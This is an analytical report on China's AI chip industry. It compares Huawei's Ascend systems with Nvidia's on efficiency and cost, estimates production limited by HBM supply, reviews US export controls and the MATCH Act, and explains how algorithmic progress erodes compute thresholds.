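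CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Twelve racks hold 32 chips each and four hold network switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The first five rows below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The other rows are calculated from them, assuming that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and both systems run all year at full power.

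| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW |
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Speed per chip | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS |
| Speed per kilowatt | 1.24 PFLOPS | 0.54 PFLOPS |
| Electricity per year | 1.27 GWh | 4.90 GWh |
| Electricity cost per year | $102,000 | $392,000 |
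| Yearly electricity cost per PFLOPS | $565 | $1,306 |

Huawei's system does arithmetic 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much power. For the same amount of arithmetic, it uses 2.3 times as much electricity. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, which makes it more suitable for serving models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

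The network uses part of the extra power. Nvidia connects the chips within its rack with copper cables, which use little power but only work over short distances. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, so it uses 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each one failed on average once in 100 years, the system would still have about 69 failures a year. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) points out that Nvidia designed a similar machine with 256 chips in 2022 but never produced it, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei says it has since made its optical links 100 times more reliable and can switch to a backup path before software detects a fault.

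Huawei's newest system, the Atlas 950, has about 16 percent more memory bandwidth per kilowatt than CloudMatrix but is much less efficient at 16-bit calculation. A cabinet uses about 100 kW and delivers 0.31 PFLOPS per kilowatt at 16 bits. Typical efficiency will be better if 100 kW is a maximum, but the cabinet would have to use less than 58 kW to match CloudMatrix. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the 910C can't, and delivers 1.14 PFLOPS per kilowatt in that format. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s would deliver about 6.1 if it used 160 kW, and Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. The efficiency gap between Huawei and Nvidia is therefore growing.

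Xu promised that a full Atlas 950 system of 8,192 chips would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's first Rubin rack. But Huawei's system would fill 160 cabinets, and each of the 128 that hold AI chips would have only about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's rack. Huawei's product page now lists a maximum of 1,024 chips. By Xu's comparison, a system of that size would be slightly slower than one Rubin rack.

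Larger systems also have slower routes inside them. Every chip in a GB200 rack can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that the 8,192-chip design can't guarantee this, because data traveling between distant chips shares parts of the network. The design suits models built from many separate "experts", of which only a few handle each token, because Huawei can place the experts on different chips and the messages between them are very small. A model with heavier traffic between chips would be harder to train.

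### When cheap electricity helps

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, support the first half of that claim. They estimated the annual output of the power plants each country had added over five years and subtracted the growth in demand. China had added a surplus of more than 400 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, against 90 in the United States.

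China can easily power every AI chip it makes, even if the chips are inefficient. A surplus of 400 TWh a year would run about 46 gigawatts of equipment around the clock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each chip used 1.5 kW, including its share of the network and cooling, together they would use about 20 TWh a year, or 5 percent of the surplus.

Whether cheap power makes those chips competitive depends on what they are used for. The table compares the combined cost of a chip and four years of electricity, again at 8 cents and full power. It leaves out buildings and staff. The chip prices are rough figures from Epoch AI, and the one for the 950DT is only an assumption.

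| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Electricity for four years | $4,400 | $6,200 |
| Cost per PFLOPS at 4 bits | $12,200 | $3,400 |
| Cost per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $6,100 | $5,800 |

Even with free electricity, Huawei's chip would cost $10,000 per PFLOPS, nearly three times as much as Nvidia's, because most of the expense is the chip itself. Their costs per unit of memory bandwidth are close enough that electricity prices can determine which chip is cheaper. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 950DT costs about $5,500 per TB/s, slightly less than a B300 running on 8-cent power. Cheap electricity can therefore offset inefficient chips in decode, but probably not in prefill or large-scale training.

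China's electricity surplus also helps only where the power is available. Goujon and colleagues note that training a frontier model requires a large supply of power in one place, and a national surplus may be spread over many provinces. Buyers abroad don't benefit from the surplus. A Malaysian data center with a fixed 100-megawatt connection could run about 124,000 PFLOPS of GB200 systems, or 54,000 PFLOPS of CloudMatrix. If the operator chose CloudMatrix, it would give up more than half of its possible computing power, even if the electricity were free.

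### The move toward specialized chips

Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) can run almost any AI program. Several Chinese companies instead build application-specific chips, which give up some of this flexibility to do a narrower set of calculations more efficiently. The Next Web puts Huawei's Ascend, Cambricon's Siyuan series and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 in this group, while Moore Threads and others still make GPUs. Alibaba claims that the M890, launched in May 2026, has three times the performance of its predecessor, which shows rapid progress but not how the chip compares with Nvidia's.

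Export controls give Chinese companies more reason to specialize their chips, because a company that can't get the best manufacturing has to get more performance from each square millimeter of silicon. Specialized chips also suit the Chinese market, where much of the demand comes from serving models to hundreds of millions of users. Companies outside China specialize too, including Google, which trains and serves its models on its own specialized chips.

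Flexibility is most valuable when models change. Designers have to guess years ahead which calculations models will need, and a chip designed around today's calculations may run the next model slowly. Huawei seems to have taken this risk seriously, because the Ascend 950 is more like a GPU than its predecessors were. It adds support for the style of programming that CUDA uses, and Huawei used scarce silicon area for this even while making the chip smaller.

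Splitting one chip into a prefill version and a decode version creates another risk, because buyers have to predict how much of each kind of work they will have. DeepSeek's service already reuses stored results for most of its input, which leaves little prefill to do. An operator that bought too many 950PRs, the prefill version, could use them for decode, but they have only 40 percent of the 950DT's bandwidth. Leaving them idle would still use power. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three specialized designs from outside China used 10 to 60 percent more power when idle than Nvidia and AMD GPUs did. Chinese chips may behave differently, but any specialized chip has to stay busy to deliver its promised savings.

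Su Lian Jye, an Omdia analyst quoted by The Next Web, expects these chips to suit companies with strong engineering teams and a clear plan, and companies with mixed workloads to prefer GPUs. Alibaba can design chips around its own services, but a foreign data center that rents to many customers has to handle their varied workloads, and it must support another set of software for each Chinese chip family it buys.

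### Where Chinese hardware is already good enough

Chinese hardware is good enough for a task when a better chip would make little difference to the user or to the total cost. For buyers in China, it is already good enough to serve popular Chinese models at ordinary chatbot speeds. At 20 tokens per second, an answer appears faster than most people can read it, and the CloudMatrix results show that even 910C chips can sustain that speed for many users at once. The greater speed of Nvidia's chips matters much more for a coding agent that writes thousands of tokens before a person sees the result.

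Recommendation systems are another good match, because Huawei designed the 950PR partly for them and shopping and video companies run them in huge volumes. Smaller training jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a company's data, are also feasible if the buyer can tolerate some lost time. Pre-training a frontier model is still much harder.

Chinese chips suit fewer uses for a buyer abroad that can get a B300. They make the most sense for decode on a few well-supported models, at a site with spare power and a supplier willing to offer a discount. They could also handle work that isn't urgent, such as sorting a bank's documents overnight, because the operator can restart the job if a chip fails and still finish before the bank opens.

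## How many AI chips China can make and export

Huawei designs its own AI chips but depends on other companies for most of the manufacturing, and US rules affect several steps in the process.

### From design to finished chip

The factories Huawei can use limit the chips it can design. US rules bar it from using TSMC, so it relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about twice as many.

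That gap comes largely from lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Under US pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Chinese factories therefore use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength and can't print the finest lines in one pass. Instead, engineers split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn.

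IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have more than 300 in operation. Each extra pass through a DUV machine takes time and adds another chance of error, so a factory that relies on extra passes finishes fewer wafers and gets fewer working chips from each one.

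The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A packaging company joins the good dies to their memory on a shared base. China is strong at packaging because foreign chipmakers outsourced it there for decades, but each failed package wastes good processors and scarce HBM.

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to finish after its wafer is started, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC. Most wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 will therefore become chips in 2027.

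### A worked estimate

The number of chips that a factory's processors allow is:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Huawei's Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each. A standard wafer, 300 millimeters across, holds about 143 of them after allowing for waste at the edge. A simple formula for yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

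yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters. An assumed yield of 70 percent for that chip implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter, and at that rate 35 percent of the Ascend dies would work. One wafer would give about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. If packaging succeeded 80 percent of the time, 20 of those chips would work.

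*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A tenth of that capacity would be 72,000 wafers a year, enough for about 1.45 million Ascend chips.

Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. The last column of the table is based on this estimate.

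| Change | Chips the processors allow | Chips with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 million | 240,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 2.9 million | 240,000 |
| Half as many defects | 2.4 million | 240,000 |
| Dies as large as the 910C's | 0.41 million | 240,000 |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 1.45 million | 480,000 |

Larger dies sharply reduce processor output. The older 910C's dies are 66 percent larger, and a wafer yields 72 percent fewer good ones because fewer fit and each is more likely to contain a defect.

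The final number depends mostly on the supply of Chinese HBM. The processor estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because SMIC's real yields are secret and Huawei may be able to sell some faulty dies with the broken parts switched off. But the estimate would have to fall by more than 80 percent before processors became scarcer than Chinese HBM. Huawei can make more chips than the last column shows only by using foreign HBM or slower memory, and in 2026 it did both.

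### Output in 2026

The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by chip type and converts it into H100-equivalents, using theoretical arithmetic speed.

| Chip and memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
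| Huawei total | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Nvidia total | 5.9 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is still only 6 percent. About 43 percent of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

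Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon, the largest of them, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware warned that factory capacity, yields and HBM supply could hold it back. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's AI compute production, while Morgan Stanley figures reported by The Next Web put its share of the domestic market at 62 percent. Scaling up Huawei's output using those shares puts China's total at about 1.1 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's output. The higher figure is rougher because it is based on Huawei's share of sales rather than its share of computing power.

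### How earlier forecasts turned out

US officials and analysts have disagreed widely about Chinese output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports the Commerce Department's 2025 estimate and adds two scenarios of its own. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes Huawei's internal plans. The last column below gives Epoch AI's estimates.

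| Source | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 Huawei chips in 2025 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Under 1 million in 2026 without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's plan | September 2025 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 | 430,000 |
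| McGuire | December 2025 | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026, or 2 million in an aggressive case | 1.5 million |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Under 3 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, or 4 percent in the aggressive case | Just under 4 percent |

The Commerce Department's figure was far too low as a forecast of finished chips. It was closer to the number China could make alone, because many of the 2025 chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

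Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, but it nearly doubled. They had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed half of its 2026 chips to use it. Their narrower forecast, that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, was close to Epoch AI's estimate. The two aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI uses some data from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

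Most of these forecasts underestimated the number of chips. McGuire's forecast of Huawei's share of compute was more accurate, because Nvidia's output also grew quickly and Huawei's extra chips were weak.

### Controls on production

The United States tries to limit Chinese production by restricting chipmaking equipment, HBM and access to foreign factories.

The equipment controls cover only certain machines and certain uses. Whether a Chinese factory may buy a machine can depend on whether the factory makes advanced chips, so a company could evade the controls by buying a machine for an ordinary production line and later using it to make more advanced chips. Patel and colleagues point out that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometer chips like Huawei's. Component suppliers in countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland, could also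 keep selling parts for Chinese-made tools.

BIS announced its control on HBM on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. The press had discussed the control for months before the announcement, and China accumulated about 13 million stacks altogether.

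The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 addresses a similar failure at TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained them through a shell company. The rule presumes that advanced chips from unapproved designers are controlled, and in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways factories can overcome that presumption. Morrison Foerster says the available routes now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

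That change matters because a front company can give a factory a false description of its customer. In 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through front companies. Even if those chips were below the AI limits, making them in Taiwan would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend.

### Why allies hold back

China's existing chipmaking machines need spare parts, repairs and software updates. US rules restrict American companies and engineers from supporting advanced Chinese factories, but foreign companies can still service many of the machines they have sold. A ban on new sales therefore leaves China with a large stock of machines that foreign engineers help keep running.

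Japan and the Netherlands have their own export controls, and the United States routinely exempts their companies from its equipment rules. Patel and colleagues found that the two countries often matched new US controls six months late or not at all. Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The mismatch also affects high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making the vertical connections through an HBM stack requires etching machines, which are sold by both Lam Research, an American company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. Epoch AI lists Lam's machines as controlled and Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled.

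Japan has a strong commercial reason to hold back, since many of its key suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China in 2025. It also has reason to fear retaliation, because China restricted rare earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010.

The Dutch government has similar concerns about ASML. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) projects that the company will earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China. The government also objects to Washington making the decision. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. IO+ adds that US exemptions for American companies have made the demands on ASML look unfair. China has also adopted penalties for foreign companies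 that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could violate Chinese rules by obeying American ones.

### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to bring allies' controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in line with US controls. On December 8, House and Senate negotiators included it in their drafts of the annual defense bill. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would give allies 150 days to match US controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Servicing equipment in Chinese factories would require a license. Factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

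Supporters of the bill see DUV machines as the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. Representative John Moolenaar, one of its sponsors, argues that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The bill would also make the controls harder to avoid through subsidiaries and front companies, according to the American Action Forum.

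Critics told IO+'s sources that Chinese chipmakers might respond to a servicing ban by taking apart and copying ASML's machines. They also said a ban would put as much as $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion it earns from servicing in China.

The effect on AI chips would build up gradually as machines broke down. If a DUV machine ran 70 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, it would process 22 percent fewer wafers. Huawei has spare processor capacity, so SMIC could lose that much without making fewer Ascends. But memory factories also use DUV machines, and a similar loss at China's largest memory maker would reduce the supply of memory, which is already the scarcest part.

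### Chinese memory

That company, CXMT, had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Much of the increase came from ordinary memory, which has become more expensive worldwide, so revenue growth is a poor measure of its progress in HBM.

In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) wrote in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Huawei does ship chips with its own brand of HBM, but it hasn't said who manufactures the memory.

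Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). A broker in Shenzhen said one unit of an advanced type of HBM cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

The shortage has also raised the price of finished chips. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) puts the Ascend 950DT at more than $37,000 in September, up 20 to 50 percent in two months. The earlier comparison with Nvidia's B300 assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000. At $37,000, it costs about $10,400 per TB/s of memory bandwidth, including four years of electricity, compared with $5,800 for the B300. That makes Huawei's chip much more expensive even for the work that suits it best.

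SemiAnalysis forecasts that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will expand its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that this would let Huawei make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, but its chips would deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte of memory, up from 2.7 times.

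In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be enough to change what Chinese developers can do, even if Nvidia stayed far ahead.

Huawei is also designing a different kind of HBM. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, says that in February Huawei's researchers will present a stack with a data connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. The design bonds five layers of whole wafers, a method for which China can still import most of the machines. But a conference paper doesn't show that a factory can make the stack cheaply or in large numbers.

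### Chinese equipment and EUV

Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. In March 2026 another Chinese company, Naura, introduced a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins layers of silicon directly through tiny copper pads. Huawei wants to use this technique to stack processor layers and make up for SMIC's larger transistors, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

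China still buys many of its best chipmaking tools abroad. At Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. These purchases help China make better chips but don't make it self-reliant in equipment.

EUV is harder because the machine needs an extremely powerful light source, near-perfect mirrors and precise positioning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready for production until after 2030. Until then, SMIC can improve its DUV processes, but doing so requires more passes, lowers output and raises costs.

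### Can China supply other countries?

Huawei wants to sell AI systems abroad. It promoted its large Ascend systems to foreign customers at the 2026 Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei is exploring.

There is little evidence of large sales abroad. The Malaysian project that officials announced and then disowned in 2025 involved 3,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to at most 2,400 H100s. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. By comparison, the 70,000 Nvidia GB300s that Washington authorized for two Gulf companies are equivalent to about 159,000 H100s, or 18 percent of Huawei's 2026 output.

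Huawei has no obvious surplus to export. The company admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order Huawei's 950PR chip (RTHK, 2026), and each is large enough to buy many of the chips Huawei might otherwise sell abroad.

Beijing could still export some chips for political reasons despite shortages at home. Suppose a country needs 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and wants a tenth of them from China as insurance against a US cut-off. That would take about 17,000 of Huawei's chips, or a little over 1 percent of its output. China could spare that many for each of a few important partners. But if buyers worldwide wanted Huawei to supply a tenth as much compute as Nvidia does, they would need 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei makes.

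Buyers also face a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because the chips were probably made with US technology and without the necessary license. A foreign bank or cloud company with business in the United States has to weigh that risk even if Huawei offers a good price.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers and money they had lacked. The Next Web reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to roughly zero, while Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Beijing's own rules against buying Nvidia chips account for part of the shift, but the US controls gave Beijing a reason to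 impose those rules.

Beijing was pursuing self-reliance in chips long before 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a second, larger one in 2019. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set a goal of making 70 percent of core components and materials at home by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. In July 2022, three months before the first of the current controls, analysts found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip on sale. Earlier US action against ZTE and Huawei had strengthened Beijing's motives, but the 2022 controls came too late to have prompted these projects.

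Supporters of the HBM controls point to their effect on production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips implies that the shortage has cut output by about 70 percent. The true loss is probably smaller, because the 5 million figure assumes that SMIC would have devoted all its advanced capacity to Ascend. Chinese negotiators also asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in 2025, which suggests that they didn't think the controls were helping China.

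The two sides are partly describing different controls. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and HBM limit how many Chinese companies can make. So far, the controls have given Chinese chipmakers more market share and investment, but have left them making fewer and weaker chips than they could have with foreign tools and memory. The controls could still speed up China's self-reliance in the long run if that investment produces competitive Chinese HBM and lithography machines.

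## Why compute thresholds lose their meaning

US rules on compute use fixed numbers, such as 4,800 TPP for a chip or, under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, 790 million TPP for a country. These numbers stay the same while hardware and algorithms improve. A quota therefore gets stricter over time because each new chip uses up more of it, while denying access to chips becomes less effective because developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing.

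### How a quota tightens

The Diffusion Rule's quotas for middle-tier countries look generous when counted in H100s, a chip from 2022. Harithas converted them into newer Nvidia chips.

| Quota | H100s | B200s | GB300s | Chips of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 1,700 | 742 | 448 | 216 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country | 50,000 | 21,987 | 13,192 | 6,373 |
| Approved national company | 320,000 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 40,772 |

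The last column assumes that AI hardware keeps doubling in performance every 1.9 years:

chips allowed = quota ÷ (TPP of one chip today × 2^(years ÷ 1.9))

Measured by TPP, the country's total computing power doesn't change, since 13,192 GB300s are equivalent to 50,000 H100s. The country falls behind because companies elsewhere keep adding chips.

Some of the loss is real, however. Harithas's figures imply a score of about 60,000 TPP for a GB300, because BIS scores a chip by its best result across bit lengths and the GB300 is especially fast at 4 bits. At 8 bits it is about as fast as a B200. A country that filled its TPP quota with GB300s instead of B200s would get 40 percent less 8-bit arithmetic.

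The November 2026 rule on remote access will tighten in the same way. Its limit of 12 million TPP equals 758 H200s but only about 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks. Unless BIS raises the limit, the rule will cover smaller and smaller data centers.

### How a denial loosens

Better algorithms, or better training data, let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. They also let it reach a higher capability with the same compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. The first effect weakens a denial over time:

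C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

C₀ is the compute a given capability requires today, g is the factor by which this requirement falls each year, and C(t) is the requirement after t years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that g is about 6, so the requirement halves in less than five months.

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train. It assumes a 90-day run in which each H100 works at 40 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed.

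| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

The 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia's disowned national project are equivalent to at most 2,400 H100s. They would be far too few for this model at first, but more than enough two years later.

To estimate g, Ho and colleagues first combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then fitted this equation:

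capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

That number is very uncertain, mainly because k comes from only three families of four models each. The three families give gains of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The threshold doesn't drift if g is 1, but if g is 50, the 10^26 model needs only 650 H100s after one year.

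Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An earlier study of pre-training up to 2023 found that compute efficiency improved about 3× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16× to 60× a year among the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. The MIRI measure is more relevant to developers trying to catch up, though some of those gains may come from copying the leaders.

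In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found much slower progress. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth as many as the run in the table.

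The rate of efficiency improvement, g, may depend on the scale of a run. Ho and colleagues assume that it is the same at every scale, but they warn that it could be higher at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. A developer with few chips would then benefit less than the formula suggests.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so the faster fall isn't a direct measure of g.

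Regulators could try to keep up by lowering their limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors must monitor more compute over time to catch training to a given level. But at g = 6, the October 2023 limit of 4,800 TPP would have had to fall to about 22 by October 2026 to offset three years of progress. A limit that low would cover consumer electronics. For example, the AI processor in a recent iPhone, at 35 trillion operations per second, would score 280 if Apple counts 8-bit operations.

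### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic's models show how a training compute threshold can lose its meaning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that many used considerably less and that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. But a reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

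California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights all use 10^26 FLOPs as the mark of a frontier model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, because capable models fall below the higher threshold. At g = 6, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

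Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

His account is therefore much stronger evidence against limits on single training runs than against controls on chips. A Chinese laboratory might have enough chips for the final run but too few for the hundreds of experiments it needs to decide what to run. Chip controls reduce the number of chips it has for both.

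### Who gains from better algorithms

Efficiency also helps the developers who already have the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the same budget.

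The developer with the largest budget is therefore usually the first to reach a new capability. Companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the leader has developed more advanced capabilities.

A simple calculation shows what this means for export controls. Suppose a US laboratory has several times as much compute as a Chinese one, both amounts stay constant, and both laboratories use the same algorithms. The Chinese laboratory reaches each capability later by:

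delay in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(g)

If the ratio is 10 and g is 3, the delay is 25 months. If g is 6, the delay is 15 months, even though the US laboratory still has ten times as much compute. In the earlier hypothetical case, where controls cut China's compute by 70 percent (a ratio of 3.3), the delay would be 13 months at g = 3 but only 8 months at g = 6. Faster algorithmic progress can thus shorten the delay even when the controls restrict compute just as much.

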